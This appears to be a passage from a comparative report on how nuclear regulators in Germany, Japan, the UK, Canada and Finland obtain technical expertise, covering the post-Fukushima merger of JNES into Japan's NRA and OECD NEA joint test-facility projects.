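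According to a paper in the files of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, many technical experts still regard the ten-yearly reviews as optional, although Germany's highest courts have clearly contradicted this. This is evidence that the experts share a legal misunderstanding, but not that their engineering is lenient.

Authorities can also hire rival experts, who may question assumptions that the usual experts take for granted. The best known is the Öko-Institut, which people from the anti-nuclear movement founded in 1977. BMUKN now uses it alongside GRS. State ministries hire both the Öko-Institut and the Physikerbüro Bremen, a small consultancy, for special questions. Hiring critics also makes it harder to dismiss the authority's conclusion as the industry's own.

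Keeping a TÜV as the general expert lets it get to know the whole plant over many years. A newcomer could check one calculation but might not know how an old repair affects it. The drawback is that rivals mostly see the questions a ministry sends them, and a ministry is least likely to seek a second opinion when nobody has noticed a problem.

Courts provide another check. In a draft amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, the federal ministry, BMUKN, complained that courts were substituting their own technical judgements for those of authorities and their experts, which made it harder to defend correct licences. The lawyer Wollenteit replied that the bill would stifle debate about protecting spent fuel stores from terrorist attack and increase public distrust of the authorities. The ministry had a point, since judges are not engineers, but if courts always defer to the authority's experts, nobody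 outside the administration can make the authority answer a rival expert's objections.

### Keeping skills without power reactors

Germany's last three power reactors shut down on 15 April 2023, but the experts still have plenty of work, much of it different from before. Ten days before Neckarwestheim II closed, Baden-Württemberg licensed its dismantling, and the environment minister, Thekla Walker, promised close supervision (Regierungspräsidium Stuttgart, 2023). Before workers remove a pump or pipe, for example, the operator must permanently disconnect it without disturbing systems the site still needs. The TÜVs continue to help authorities check such work.

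Research reactors also need supervision. Niedzwiedz and Schmidt (2025), in *Managing the safety of research reactors*, count six in operation. Four produce at most two watts, and the largest, FRM II in Garching, produces 20 megawatts, less than 1% of the heat of a large power reactor. ISOE's *Country Report Germany* (2025) says that shutdowns and dismantling make reportable events less likely, which is good for safety but leaves young specialists with fewer cases to learn from.

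GRS has more ways to keep its skills, because its codes also apply to reactors abroad. It advises foreign authorities and studies waste disposal, where a safety case must cover a million years. It has also applied its methods to geothermal energy, gas pipelines and drinking water. It employs about 365 people, close to the 350 that the IAEA reported for 2015, so the phase-out has not caused its workforce to collapse. These totals don't show how many people still know how a large reactor behaves in operation.

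The authorities struggle to recruit staff. BMUKN reports that many experienced officials have retired or soon will, and that often none of the applicants has a nuclear background. It expects a new recruit to need three years of training. GRS runs courses for officials, and a shared online portal holds more than 130,000 documents. In 2020 the federal government adopted a strategy for preserving skills. It pays for doctoral posts and research groups, and in 2023 it set up two training networks, one for nuclear safety and one for radiation protection.

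The industry association KernD argues in *Positions & Debate* that Germany should keep its expertise so that it can take part in new nuclear technology and help shape international standards. Germany has reason to keep this expertise even if it never builds another reactor, because an accident in a neighbouring country could send radioactive material across the border, and BMUKN would need people who could judge within hours how bad it was.

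## Why did Japan absorb its expert body after Fukushima?

Until 2014 Japan, like Germany, kept its main nuclear expert body outside the regulator. This body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), had about 400 staff, many of whom had worked for reactor manufacturers. Its main client was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which licensed and inspected the plants. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator in September 2012 and merged JNES into it on 1 March 2014.

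### One ministry over both

NISA was set up in 2001 within the economy ministry, METI, which promoted nuclear energy. Many of its officials were generalists who changed posts every two or three years, as is usual in the Japanese civil service. An official who had just learned to follow an earthquake analysis might then move to gas safety or trade policy.

Another body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), wrote safety guides and double-checked NISA's reviews, but it could not order power companies to act. The government had strengthened it after workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura accidentally set off a chain reaction in 1999. The IAEA records that the NSC's staff grew from 20 to 92.

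The government set up JNES in October 2003, a year after Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, admitted falsifying inspection records. According to ATOMICA (2014), a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia, the government created it to examine the companies' own inspection systems. JNES also inspected plants itself, analysed their safety, did research, trained staff and helped prepare for emergencies. It organised the meetings where Japanese officials discussed drafts of the IAEA's safety standards.

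JNES was an incorporated administrative agency, so the METI minister set its goals for several years at a time and approved its plan for reaching them. The experts were separate from the regulator, but both answered to the ministry that wanted more nuclear power.

### Two inquiries, two emphases

The Diet, Japan's parliament, set up its own investigation commission, usually called NAIIC, with legal power to demand documents. In its July 2012 report, NAIIC called the accident man-made and blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees. NAIIC thought a lack of expertise had caused the capture. The companies knew more than the officials, so they could delay new rules or shape them to suit themselves.

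The government's inquiry reported in the same month. Prime Minister Naoto Kan had appointed Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer who studies how failures happen, to lead it. According to *Lessons From Fukushima*, an article comparing the investigations, Kan asked the members to act independently of the government and of the existing nuclear administration. Hatamura's group paid less attention to collusion and more to the habit of ignoring whatever fell outside the official assumptions. It wanted Japan to prepare for disasters that could devastate a wide area, however unlikely they seemed, and to keep studying the risks that remained after each round of safety measures.

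Both inquiries wanted a more independent and more expert regulator. If capture was the main problem, the regulator most needed distance from the companies. But if officials had failed to think beyond their assumptions, it needed people who would question those assumptions, and some of the best-qualified people had worked in the industry.

### What the authorities knew about the tsunami

In July 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that a magnitude 8 earthquake capable of causing a large tsunami could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where no such earthquake had been recorded. The government inquiry's chapter on prevention, the Cabinet Secretariat's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, reports that seismologists disagreed about this conclusion, and that almost none expected a magnitude 9 earthquake like the one in 2011.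 In 2006 a government disaster panel left the hypothetical Fukushima earthquake out of its planning.

That September NISA told the companies to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, which also covered very unlikely but conceivable tsunamis. TEPCO's civil engineers decided to use the 2002 evaluation. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of a ten-year follow-up inquiry by the think tank Asia Pacific Initiative, describes what followed, drawing on court records. In spring 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, which was only 10 metres above the sea. The engineers began studying a breakwater and a seawall. On 31 July Sakae Muto, the second most senior manager in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers for more research and keep the old design height in the meantime, a decision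 one of the engineers' managers saw as "buying time".

TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. NISA could have asked JNES for a confirmatory analysis years earlier, since the 2002 evaluation was public.

NISA already had good reason to worry without that figure. In 2006, NISA and JNES held a study group on flooding with the power companies, after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami flooded pumps at an Indian plant. TEPCO told the group that a wave higher than the site could cut off all power at Fukushima Daiichi. NAIIC found that NISA knew TEPCO had taken no measures against this but gave the company no specific instructions.

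TEPCO also estimated that a tsunami would exceed the plant's design height about once in 10,000 years, and concluded that the risk of core damage was not high. But that rate is 10 per 100,000 reactor-years, higher than the 6.6 that the American NUREG-1150 study had estimated for core damage from all causes at the Surry plant. Although the two figures are not directly comparable, since many waves above the design height would not have reached the reactor buildings, a reviewer familiar with such studies should have asked how many would.

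### What they knew about station blackout

The NSC's 1990 design guide said plants need not prepare for a long station blackout, because the grid connection or the diesel generators would soon be repaired. The United States had issued a rule on such blackouts two years earlier. NAIIC found that the NSC later asked the power companies to write the justification for excluding long blackouts.

In 2006 and 2008, NISA also learned from American officials about the emergency equipment that US plants had to keep after the 2001 attacks. It did not pass this information on to the Japanese companies. NAIIC thought the equipment might have prevented the accident.

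A firmer regulator might not have saved the plant. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that the government would probably have ordered a seawall based on the 2008 calculation, but that the real tsunami was larger and came from a different direction. A dissenting judge argued that TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight.

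These cases support NAIIC's finding of capture better than its explanation that the regulators lacked expertise. JNES's specialists took part in the discussion of flooding, and the danger was easy to understand, but NISA issued no order in response. A separate institute like France's IRSN might have helped by publishing a warning, but JNES answered to the same minister as NISA and had no comparable tradition of public dissent.

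### Inspectors with borrowed manuals

The evidence of weak expertise is stronger for inspections. In November 2011 it emerged that JNES had used inspection documents drafted by the companies it was inspecting. In one case, the manual for inspecting fuel made by Global Nuclear Fuel contained an error, which JNES's inspectors missed because they had not checked the manual closely beforehand. They passed the fuel rods, and the error was discovered in February 2009, just before JNES reported the certification to the government. JNES then found that it had made the same mistake in three earlier inspections of the company's fuel.

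A manufacturer's draft, like an applicant's safety case, can be a reasonable starting point, but an inspector who adopts it unchecked can only confirm that the product matches the manufacturer's description. NISA ordered JNES to correct the documents and improve its checks. JNES announced an independent committee to investigate how it had compiled them.

JNES's inspectors trusted the companies' paperwork. A shortage of technical knowledge does not fully explain this, since JNES had plenty of engineers with industry experience. Moving the inspectors to a different employer would not by itself change how much they trusted the paperwork.

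### A new regulator, then a merger

Japan abolished NISA and the NSC and opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) on 19 September 2012. A chairman and four commissioners lead it. It is administratively part of the environment ministry but makes its decisions independently. In April 2013 it also took over nuclear safeguards, radiation monitoring and the regulation of radioisotopes from other parts of government.

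The Diet also changed the law to make companies prepare for severe accidents, which had been largely voluntary, and to let the NRA apply new standards to old plants. The new standards took effect in July 2013. A "no-return" rule was meant to stop officials from going back to the ministries that promote nuclear power, where their careers might have depended on pleasing future colleagues.

The law that created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) also required the government to abolish JNES, the expert body, as soon as possible and transfer its work to the NRA. Many of the NRA's first staff came from the previous regulator, NISA, which was short of specialists. JNES already supported the NRA as a separate organisation, but without absorbing JNES, the NRA would still have had much of that shortage among its own staff.

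The cabinet approved the merger bill on 25 October 2013. The Japan Times' *Bill to bolster NRA moves forward* (2013) reports that the merger would double the NRA secretariat's staff to about 1,000, and that the bill provided for special allowances. More than half of JNES's employees were 50 or older. The allowances presumably helped persuade experienced people to accept civil service terms.

Nearly all of JNES's staff, 384 people, transferred to the NRA (Japan Times, *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency*, 2014). According to NEI Magazine, they were to inspect plants and assess designs and safety analyses, much as they had at JNES. The NRA needed them quickly because it had restart applications for 17 plants. It opened a training centre at the time of the merger so that the older engineers could teach their successors.

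### The experts who stayed outside

The NRA still gets research from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA), a state research organisation under the science ministry. JAEA has laboratories and a test reactor at Tokai, where researchers expose fuel rods to sudden bursts of power. JNES had few facilities of this kind, so absorbing it did not enable the NRA to do such experiments itself.

JAEA develops nuclear technology and runs nuclear installations, which the NRA regulates. In 2015 the NRA told the science minister that JAEA was not fit to operate Monju, an experimental fast reactor with a long record of missed equipment checks. The government decided in December 2016 to close the reactor. The NRA was evidently willing to act against an organisation whose research it relied on. JAEA's researchers might still soften advice that could harm their own organisation, and that is harder to detect.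 JAEA manages its safety research separately from its reactor operations, but both have the same president.

### What the law changed and what the merger changed

In January 2016, a 24-member IAEA team led by Philippe Jamet, a commissioner of the French regulator ASN, reviewed Japan's regulatory system. The IAEA said the NRA had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed to strengthen its technical competence as more plants prepared to restart. World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016) also reports advice on attracting competent and experienced staff.

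Nearly two years after JNES's staff had arrived, the team praised the NRA's independence, which the 2012 law had been designed to secure, but criticised its lack of expertise, which the merger was supposed to fix. The transfer had moved existing expertise into the regulator without adding much to the national supply. The NRA might have been weaker still without the JNES staff, and two years is a short time to train a specialist.

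Some of the weaknesses were legal. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that companies did not have to give inspectors the access they requested outside the quarterly inspections, and that inspections tended to follow a checklist of minimum requirements. Better engineers could not have solved these problems without new legal powers. The NRA planned to have the law revised, to nearly double its inspection staff and to send inspectors to the United States for training.

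The new inspection system was ready when an IAEA team returned in January 2020. The IAEA (2020) found significant progress, and the team welcomed the NRA's right to inspect at any time without notice. But the team's leader, Ramzi Jammal, wanted the NRA to talk more with the industry to obtain safety information, according to The Japan Times (2020). After Fukushima the NRA had reason to keep its distance from companies, and it held its meetings with them in public. This makes it harder for companies to pressure the NRA privately, but they may also be slower to mention a problem they only half understand.

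The ten-year follow-up inquiry raised a related concern about "homework style" regulation, in which the authority sets tasks, the company completes them, and everyone then treats the plant as safe (Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, 2026). The alternative is to set an objective, such as protecting residents if an accident happens, and let the company work out how to meet it. The regulator must then be able to judge a solution it did not specify, which takes more expertise than checking that the company completed set tasks.

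The length of reviews is weak evidence of the merger's effects. The owners of Sendai 1 and 2 in southern Japan and Tomari 3 in the north applied on the same day in July 2013. The NRA approved the changes at Sendai after 14 months and those at Tomari after 12 years. The Tomari review stalled largely over whether faults near the reactor could still move, and the company struggled to produce convincing evidence. At Tsuruga 2, the NRA spent nine years on a similar question and rejected the application in November 2024, its first refusal under the new standards. NISA had never refused a restart on such grounds. The new standards and a commission willing to enforce them explain these outcomes better than the transfer of JNES's engineers, although judging fault evidence still requires specialists.

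### Replacing the JNES generation

The NRA had 1,064 employees in 2025, about 6% more than after the merger. More than half of the staff who came from JNES would have been at least 61 by then, so the NRA must have replaced many of them or kept them on past the usual retirement age. The total does not show whether the replacements are as experienced as the people they replaced.

Recruitment is hard partly because of the reforms. The NRA's advisers called the no-return rule an impediment to hiring highly qualified people, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. An official who joins from another ministry has to give up a wider career. If the NRA hires from the industry instead, it gets people who know the plants but may still feel loyal to a former employer.

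The NRA also borrows staff from private companies. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by an anti-nuclear group, says that the number of these staff has risen significantly since 2012. Some come from companies that the NRA regulates or from their subcontractors, and they work in licensing departments and regional offices as well as in research. The rules forbid them to handle matters involving the company that sent them. CNIC concedes that they do not make up a particularly high proportion of the staff, but objects to having them in licensing at all.

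CNIC published its statement on 27 January 2026, the day after another IAEA review team began work in Japan. The IAEA sent the government its report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). That year, JAIF reported recommendations that the NRA match its scrutiny more closely to the risk and allow longer intervals between periodic inspections where risk assessments support it. The NRA would need enough experienced analysts of its own to check those assessments.

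## What happens where the regulator keeps most experts on its own staff?

In the United Kingdom and Canada, most of the people who assess a safety case work for the regulator, as they now do in Japan and France after the mergers there. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still hires private contractors for particular reviews. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) also pays for outside research and draws on government laboratories whose sites it licenses.

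The British figures below come from ONR's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). Canada's staff and spending totals come from the *Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission’s 2024–25 Annual Report*, its fees from CNSC's *Future-Oriented Statement of Operations for the Year Ending March 31, 2027*, and its research spending from an internal CNSC evaluation.

| | ONR, 2025/26 | CNSC, 2024–25 unless stated |
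|---|---|---|
| All staff, full-time equivalent | 658 | 1,015 |
| Total spending | £105.7 million | C$202.4 million |
| Outside research and technical support | £6.2 million | C$3.6 million (2023–24) |
| Paid by the regulated companies | 93% of income | About 70% of costs (2025–26 forecast) |

Outside help accounts for about 6% of the regulator's spending in Britain and 2% in Canada. The staff totals include inspectors, security specialists and administrators. The CNSC also has a wider remit, including uranium mines and medical uses of radiation.

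Most of the rest of the money comes from taxpayers. ONR's government grant pays for work that ONR may not charge to the industry, such as fire safety. Canadian law lets the CNSC spend its fee revenue in the year it is received or the year after. The CNSC's *Quarterly Financial Report for the Quarter Ended June 30, 2026* describes this as a way to keep up with rapid changes in workload.

### How ONR divides a design assessment

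ONR can assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site or an operator. The process, called Generic Design Assessment, is voluntary, but the government expects designers to go through it. One of the largest assessments, of a Chinese pressurised water reactor called the UK HPR1000 that was proposed for Bradwell in Essex, ran from January 2017 to January 2022.

ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) describes the final and most detailed stage of the assessment, which took 23 months. More than 40 specialist inspectors covered 21 subjects, from chemistry and civil engineering to human error. The companies behind the design submitted over 3,400 documents in this stage, of which the inspectors examined a sample. The inspectors sent a regulatory query when something was unclear and raised a regulatory observation when they saw a possible shortfall that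 needed new work. Over the full five-year assessment, there were 1,681 queries and 56 observations, and the companies made 95 changes to the design.

ONR also placed 26 contracts for technical support, worth about £9.3 million in total, an average of about £360,000 each. One was for a review of the computer codes behind the companies' safety calculations. ONR explained in its specification that its own staff could not review so many codes, in so many fields, in the time available. The contractors were to examine what each code could do, how well its developers had validated it, and whether it suited this reactor. ONR checked separately whether the companies' analysts were using the codes competently.

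The inspectors then drew their own conclusions. In the report on how the reactor would respond to faults, ONR bases its conclusions on its staff's sampling, the contractors' independent reviews and analysis, and many technical discussions with the companies. ONR accepted the design in 2022 but left 243 findings for a future operator to resolve.

Another ONR work order, *Technical Support*, has the contractor carry out the detailed technical review under ONR's direction. ONR alone judges whether the company's response is adequate, taking the contractor's opinion into account. German state ministries also keep the final decision, but they usually have a TÜV assess the whole application. ONR gives its contractors only selected questions, and an inspector in the same field reads the answers. The inspector has to be an intelligent customer, particularly where ONR hired the contractor because its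 own staff lacked the skill.

### Who the contractors are

ONR uses a standing group of contractors instead of starting a new search for each job. According to ONR's *New Technical Services Framework* (2022), it chose seven prime contractors by competition to provide extra capacity and niche skills it lacks. ONR's *Technical Services Framework* divides the work into lots covering subjects such as structural integrity, risk assessment and cyber security. Smaller firms have to approach the prime contractor for their lot.

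ONR calls the seven "nuclear supply chain organisations", so some of them probably also work for companies it regulates. The NRC faces the same conflict of interest with private firms, and a small country has fewer alternatives.

The framework was due to end in October 2026, and ONR announced plans to renew it in *Provision of a Technical Services Framework*. BidSonar, a tender-tracking site, lists the successor as four lots worth £180 million, starting in November 2026. Such a value is normally a ceiling on orders. ONR spent £3.6 million on technical support in 2025/26.

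### Canada's technical branch

The CNSC separates its experts from its decision-makers more formally than ONR does. Its staff advise the Commission, a tribunal of independent, part-time members. The Commission holds its proceedings in public and broadcasts them online, and a funding programme helps outsiders take part.

Most of the technical specialists belong to the Technical Support Branch. *The TSB Role* (Elder, 2018) reports 280 staff in 17 divisions, grouped into four directorates. One directorate covers engineering, fuel, accident analysis and probabilistic risk assessment. The other three cover environment and radiation protection, human performance and management, and security and safeguards. The branch challenges the companies' safety cases and gives documented recommendations to the branch that runs regulatory operations. Staff can move between the two branches.

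Elder, who headed the technical branch at the time, called it "an excellent example of an effective internal TSO". The IAEA gave a more detached view of the Canadian system in 2024, when its team followed up on a 2019 review. According to the CNSC, the team closed many of the earlier findings and confirmed that the regulatory framework was strong. These results concern the whole system, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of keeping experts on the regulator's staff.

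### Laboratories the CNSC does not control

Canadian Nuclear Laboratories runs research sites that belong to Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state corporation. AECL spends C$76 million a year on a research programme for federal departments and agencies, about 21 times the CNSC's own budget for outside research. The CNSC helps choose the projects through the programme's committees. It was a primary stakeholder in 43 of the 90 continuing projects recommended for funding in 2024–25, and in 24 of the 45 new ones.

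In the internal evaluation, the CNSC asked its staff whether this research met their needs. Most of the staff who run the CNSC's research programme thought the research fitted the agency's priorities well. Most senior managers who knew enough to comment disagreed, and said AECL's internal priorities sometimes determined the work. Some other staff thought it was less relevant to the CNSC's immediate needs.

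The evaluators interviewed only people already familiar with the research, and only two outside partners, so the split may not represent the whole organisation. But the managers' complaint is what one would expect, because the body that owns the laboratories also manages most of the money, as with the NRC and the DOE. The research is confidential to the federal government, so outsiders can't check whether the researchers ask awkward questions.

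The CNSC also licenses the laboratories' sites and reports regularly on their safety, with the reports available on Canada's Open Government Portal. The CNSC therefore relies on research from an organisation it inspects, as Japan's regulator does with JAEA. Who runs the laboratories has also become a political question. In April 2026 a parliamentary committee discussed their management by US companies, according to MyParliament's *Natural Resources Meeting #34* (2026).

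The CNSC's budget is far too small for it to own the laboratories. North Renfrew Times' *AECL funding to dip* reports that the government planned to give AECL C$559.6 million for the laboratories in 2026–27, including C$352 million for capital spending. The CNSC plans to spend C$207.3 million in total that year.

### Finland shares its specialists with industry

Finland has five power reactors and a small pool of specialists. Its regulator, STUK, reviews safety cases with its own staff and turns to VTT, a state-owned research centre, for independent analyses and research. VTT also works for the companies that own the reactors.

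The reactor owners pay a levy that funds a common programme of safety research. The programme gives specialists steady work between licence applications, and no company can withdraw its share because it dislikes a result. STUK and the companies can use the same measurements and models, so a small country doesn't have to pay for them twice.

Sharing a research centre also means that an error in a shared model can affect both sides of a review. VTT can assign different people to STUK and to an operator in a field with 20 specialists, but hardly in a field with two. STUK's own reviewers are then the main protection against such errors, so STUK needs in-house knowledge more when it shares a research centre with operators.

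### Memory and speed

Staff who stay for years can reuse what they learned from an earlier case. ONR did this with the BWRX-300, the small reactor that the NRC approved for Clinch River. It had already assessed a larger boiling water reactor, the UK ABWR, from 2013 to 2017. Its *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300* (2025) explains that inspectors did not repeat that work where the design and methods were the same or very similar. They concentrated on new features, such as the isolation condensers, and compared findings with American and Canadian regulators.

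They covered 21 subjects in 12 months and found no fundamental shortfall, but raised three observations, including one about leaks that valves cannot isolate. The 12 months are not comparable with the HPR1000's five years, because this vendor chose to stop before the most detailed stage.

A regulator that employs its own experts can still lose their knowledge when they leave, partly because written records don't capture all of it. ONR lists the loss of critical information among its main strategic risks, and admits that it has no central store of knowledge and records it inconsistently. It moved its management system to a new platform during the year, and is planning a longer programme to improve how it keeps and shares knowledge.

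In-house staff can also start work without a contract. In the Canadian evaluation, several people said it could take six months to issue a research agreement after the paperwork was ready. They said this delayed results and sometimes left money unspent. A few senior managers said the research did not arrive in time for decisions. Two other federal bodies avoided some of the delay by agreeing terms with suppliers in advance, much as ONR does with its framework.

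The CNSC is proud that it licensed construction of the BWRX-300 at Darlington within 24 months. It was the first such reactor licence in Canada in more than 50 years. In-house experts may have helped, but one case isn't enough to separate their contribution from that of the design, the applicant or the deadline.

### Surges and rare skills

A regulator with permanent staff has to guess how much work will arrive. ONR's accounts show how contractors absorb some of the uncertainty.

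| Year | Staff costs (£ million) | Technical support (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | 60.5 | 2.9 |
| 2022/23 | 64.6 | 1.0 |
| 2023/24 | 71.0 | 1.2 |
| 2024/25 | 74.0 | 2.3 |
| 2025/26 | 76.5 | 3.6 |

Staff costs rose every year, while spending on technical support fell by two-thirds after the HPR1000 assessment and then more than tripled. ONR budgeted £8.0 million for technical support in 2025/26 but spent £4.4 million less because programmes moved, it needed different advice, and its own staff did some of the work. At ONR's average staff cost, £4.4 million would pay for about 38 people for a year. If ONR had hired them permanently based on the forecast, many might have had too little to do.

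Canada faces a larger surge. *The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's 2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026) lists reviews of four new reactor projects and an underground waste repository. The commission plans for 1,100 staff, 85 more than in 2024–25. It plans no cuts under the government's spending review, but has promised to reduce administrative burden under a separate review of red tape.

A regulator with enough money may still not find the specialists it needs. About half the people who discussed the question in the CNSC's evaluation thought Canada's research community was large enough to meet the regulator's requests. Others said that some tenders drew few replies and that a small community was divided between work for the regulator and work for industry. One said that the CNSC sends much of the research abroad to get an independent view. The CNSC is trying to enlarge the pool of researchers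 through a C$15 million programme of university grants for research on small reactors. ONR pays extra to retain people with niche skills, but it too reports a shortage across the sector.

### When an in-house expert disagrees

IRSN could publish an opinion its regulator did not like. A specialist at the CNSC or ONR works for the organisation that will have to defend the decision, and usually raises any disagreement with a manager first. The CNSC has an "open door" policy for raising concerns and a formal non-concurrence process for staff who cannot support a conclusion. If a technical dispute reaches the highest level, the head of the technical branch settles it.

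These procedures are better than relying on courage, but their existence does not show how often staff use them or whether they change decisions. Public hearings add some protection because outsiders can question the staff's advice before the Commission decides. Outsiders can do this much better if they know that the staff disagreed.

### Britain's regulatory review

In January 2025 the British prime minister commissioned a taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to examine nuclear regulation. In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) described problems across the sector with pay, outsourcing to consultants, an ageing workforce and a shortage of experienced people. It raised the possibility of temporarily increasing ONR's capacity. But ONR cut its workforce sooner than planned, and its average number of staff fell from 668 to 658 in 2025/26.

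The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), focused more on the number of bodies involved in a decision. It proposed a single commission to make the final ruling on major nuclear questions, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Until the commission exists, one regulator, normally ONR, would lead on each project. The taskforce also wanted to merge the defence nuclear safety regulator into ONR, partly to use scarce staff better. The UK Government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. The target for completing the reforms is the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*.

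A lead regulator could save applicants from answering the same question twice. But it would not create more specialists, and merging two teams frees staff only where the teams' work overlaps.

In July 2026 the government announced that oversight of ONR's governance would pass from the Department for Work and Pensions to the energy department on 1 August, which also affects ONR's independence. The energy department is responsible for nuclear policy, and in 2023 it asked ONR to assess the BWRX-300. ONR says no policy functions will change, and the grant that moves with the oversight is less than 5% of ONR's budget. But the old arrangement was closer to GSG-12's advice on keeping the regulator's budget away from departments that promote nuclear power.

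## How do countries share nuclear test facilities?

Even regulators with many experts on staff need measurements, but most cannot afford test reactors and large models of cooling systems. Countries therefore share these facilities, mainly through the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body. Its members have completed close to 60 joint projects, according to the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects*.

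### Why computer codes need experiments

Some equations in an accident code come from basic physics, but others are formulas that researchers fitted to measurements of, for example, how fast steam condenses on a cold wall. Such a formula may fail at pressures, temperatures or pipe sizes outside the range of the original tests. Engineers therefore validate a code by comparing its results with experiments.

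Some experiments isolate one process, while others imitate a whole cooling system because condensation in one place can change the flow everywhere else. In RASPLAV, a joint project in Russia, researchers studied molten reactor materials and unexpectedly found that iron influences how the melt circulates at the bottom of the vessel.

### Scaling down a reactor

Suppose a reactor gives off 30 megawatts of decay heat and has 100 tonnes of water to boil away. At atmospheric pressure, it takes about 2.26 megajoules to turn a kilogram of hot water into steam, so the reactor loses about 13 kilograms a second and the water lasts just over two hours. In a model with a hundredth of the water and a hundredth of the power, one tonne heated at 0.3 megawatts also lasts just over two hours.

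The model should be as tall as the reactor, because natural circulation depends on the height over which hot water rises and cold water sinks. A full-height pipe that holds a hundredth of the water must have a tenth of the original diameter. This gives it ten times as much wall per litre of water, so the water loses heat faster and meets more friction than in the reactor.

Researchers check for such distortions by simulating the same accident in facilities of different sizes. PKL in Germany has 1/145 of the volume of the reactor it imitates, and LSTF in Japan has 1/48. Both are full height, and both have simulated a small pipe break combined with a failure of the high-pressure emergency pumps. Researchers can trust a code more if it predicts both results well, but applying it to a real plant still means extrapolating from 1/48 scale.

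### How a joint project works

The NEA's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012) describes the usual procedure. An organisation that runs a test facility proposes a programme to the NEA's safety committee, and experts from member countries comment on it. The NEA then drafts an agreement with a technical annex and invites countries to join. The host country typically pays about half the cost.

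The participants' management board decides on spending and programme changes, with technical advice from a programme review group. Some projects leave one or two tests undecided so that members can choose them after seeing the early results.

ATLAS, a model cooling system at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, is in its fourth joint phase, which began in January 2025 and runs to December 2028. According to the NEA's *Advanced Thermal-hydraulic Test Loop for Accident Simulation (ATLAS) Project*, this phase has a budget of €4.6 million for ten tests. Its 20 partners come from Belgium, Canada, China, France, Germany, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The average cost of a test has risen from about €310,000 in the first phase to €460,000, but the operators have added a model containment, so the facility can now do more.

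For some tests, the host gives the teams the facility's dimensions and starting conditions, and each team submits a prediction before seeing the measurements. These blind predictions are stronger evidence than later calculations, because a team that knows the answer can adjust uncertain inputs until its results fit. Between 1974 and 2012 the NEA's safety committee sponsored 50 exercises, some of them blind, that each compared calculations with a carefully specified experiment. The exercises also showed a "user effect", in which teams running the same code got different results.

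Participants get all the results. Others usually have to wait until three years after the project ends, and can then request the data if they work for an organisation in an NEA member country. Outside critics who do not may never get the data.

### LOFT, PKL and CABRI

LOFT, the Idaho test reactor that the NRC and ERDA had to negotiate over in the 1970s, became the NEA's first joint project solely for safety research. The United States proposed the project after finishing its own test programme, and ten countries joined in 1983. LOFT had about 1/50 of the volume of a large pressurised water reactor and was the only such scale model with a nuclear core.

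The partners ran eight experiments. Four covered small breaks and the loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Two simulated the sudden break of a main coolant pipe, one under American licensing assumptions and one under British ones. In the last two, the operators let the fuel overheat until its metal tubes ruptured and released radioactive gas, which provided data that electrically heated models cannot.

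PKL helped to resolve the narrower question of whether the chain reaction could restart after a small leak in a pressurised water reactor. The cooling water contains boron, which absorbs neutrons and restrains the reaction. After a small leak, steam can condense into water without boron and collect in the pipes. If circulation then resumes, it could carry this water into the core and leave too little boron there to restrain the reaction.

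The PKL tests showed that circulation would not restart in several loops at once. Even under adverse conditions, the water entering the vessel would contain at least 700 parts per million of boron. In its review, the NEA considers the question closed experimentally, but analysts must still calculate whether that much boron is enough for a particular core. Framatome, which also sells reactors and fuel, operates the facility (NEA, 2021).

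CABRI, a test reactor in France, exposes used fuel rods to a sudden surge of power, like the one that could follow if a control rod shot out of the core. A joint project to run these tests began in 2000, and its current term runs to 2026. In 2002 the project ran two tests with liquid sodium around the rod. Sodium could not reproduce what happens when water on a hot rod turns to steam, so the partners decided to replace the sodium loop with a pressurised water loop. They planned to make the change in 2003 and 2004, but technical problems and safety upgrades delayed it for years.

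### What the loss of Halden meant

The Halden reactor in Norway was the NEA's longest-running shared facility. It started up in 1959, produced up to 25 megawatts of heat and could hold many experiments at once. In its *Evaluation of the Swedish participation in the Halden Reactor Project 2006–2014* (2016), the Swedish regulator SSM counted over a hundred participating organisations, including regulators, power companies and fuel manufacturers.

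Halden's simulated loss-of-coolant accidents improved knowledge of how fuel pellets break up, shift inside the swollen tube and escape when it bursts. Power companies want to use fuel for longer, which can make these effects worse. Researchers in many countries also used Halden's data to validate their computer codes, according to the NEA (2019).

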